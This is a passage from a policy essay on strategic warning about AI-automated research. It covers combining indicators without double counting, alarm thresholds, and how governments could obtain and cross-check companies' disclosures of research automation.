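| Two signals that always occur together | 0.25 × 6 × 1 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Two partly related signals | 0.25 × 6 × 2 = 3 | 75% |

The ratio for the second signal must account for the first. If a company introduces a better coding tool, its staff report more uplift and it also produces more code, so the extra code adds little evidence once analysts have seen the staff survey. Similarly, the forecasts that changed after METR's report on Anthropic add almost no evidence beyond the report, because it was the main reason they changed.

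Analysts could reduce double counting if they sorted indicators by data source. A staff survey, a securities filing and a set of internal scores may all depend on the same company's judgment. A cloud provider's record of the company's computing use and an independent uplift experiment would corroborate any one of them better than the other two would. Even these two could share an innocent cause, such as a new product that requires more research.

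### Early alarms and false ones

A government can also choose how many signals it requires before raising an alarm. Suppose two independent signals each have a 60% chance of appearing in the weapon-like world and a 10% chance in the general-purpose world.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Chance of an alarm if weapon-like | Chance of a false alarm if general-purpose | Probability after an alarm, from 20% |
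|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen signal appears | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Either signal appears | 84% | 19% | 53% |
| Both signals appear | 36% | 1% | 90% |

Waiting for both signals almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly two-thirds of real dangers. Raising the alarm as soon as either one appears catches most of those dangers and gives an earlier warning.

The best rule depends on what the government would do next. If the costs are comparable, it should respond when:

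probability of danger > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)

If missing a real danger would be nine times as harmful as responding to a false one, the threshold is 10%. An analyst who starts at 20% would then support the response without any signal. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and either signal is enough. If a false alarm is four times as harmful, perhaps because the response could start a war, the threshold is 80% and the government needs both signals. The alarm level should therefore vary with the response, and be lower for precautions that do little harm if mistaken than for dangerous responses.

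Setting the trigger on a single measure involves a similar choice. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August, a trigger at an uplift of 3 would go off ten months before a trigger at 9. But AI may well reach an uplift of 3 in a general-purpose world too.

An indicator with a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter has a 46% chance of producing at least one within three years, if the quarters are independent. After a few false alarms, officials may ignore a real warning. A second check, such as a repeated experiment, would make false alarms less likely but use up some of the lead time.

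### Getting the data out

In March 2025, METR asked the US government to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research. Existing disclosure laws focus on catastrophic harm and don't require such a figure.

The simplest remedy is for companies to publish one regularly. Naam wants them to compete over transparency, and credits OpenAI with setting a standard that Google is starting to follow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that private audits are of limited use while companies make few standardized claims for auditors to verify. Cotra is writing about loss of control of AI, but measurements of research speed also lack standardization. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether AI has doubled a company's pace because they chose different starting dates.

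METR has also proposed that companies disclose more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including unreleased ones. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* describes several tiers of disclosure, in which a company could share the most sensitive details only with a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. The main concern is loss of control, as in METR's proposal for giving the public better information about such risks. For strategic warning, companies would also need to report how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, with dates.

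Disclosure can help rivals, though some figures help them much more than others. If a company reports that AI has doubled its pace, competitors learn that automation works but not how to do it. A detailed breakdown of how it uses its computing would also reveal which research it considers promising. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment protected the company's methods but left outsiders unable to check the conclusions.

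Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Those totals would protect companies, but they could hide differences between developers that matter for strategic warning. Suppose two developers have equal numbers of chips, and one uses 20% of them for AI-run research while the other uses 70%. The average is 45%, the same as if both used 45%. A government would therefore need each company's figures, even if it published only the average. Other countries would still see only the average, so at most one government would have the information it needs for warning.

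The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* goes much further and proposes that the US and China open all their AI research to each other. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026) describes the rule as roughly that everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see, and can run the same experiments. This would make a lead very hard to hide. It would also remove much of the lead, because each side would get the other's discoveries, although differences in chips and military deployment would remain. The plan requires an agreement between the US and China, which have more reason than any other two countries to distrust each other's reports.

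Any published trigger also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Chan and colleagues expect that some might understate automation to avoid government intervention. PulseAugur mentions that developers may also avoid looking for risks they would have to disclose. For example, a company that fears the result of an uplift experiment can choose not to run one. Regulators could require companies to take the measurement on a fixed schedule and report the figure with its margin of error, instead of whether it has passed a limit.

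They could also choose figures that can be checked against one another. A company that hides research agents from its computing report has to either label that computing as something else or leave it out. If it calls the work customer service, its token sales will be too low for the amount of computing it reports. If it leaves the work out, its reported total will be too low for the power its data centers use. It could still describe the agents as ordinary experiments, so inspectors would need to examine a random sample of the jobs running on its chips.
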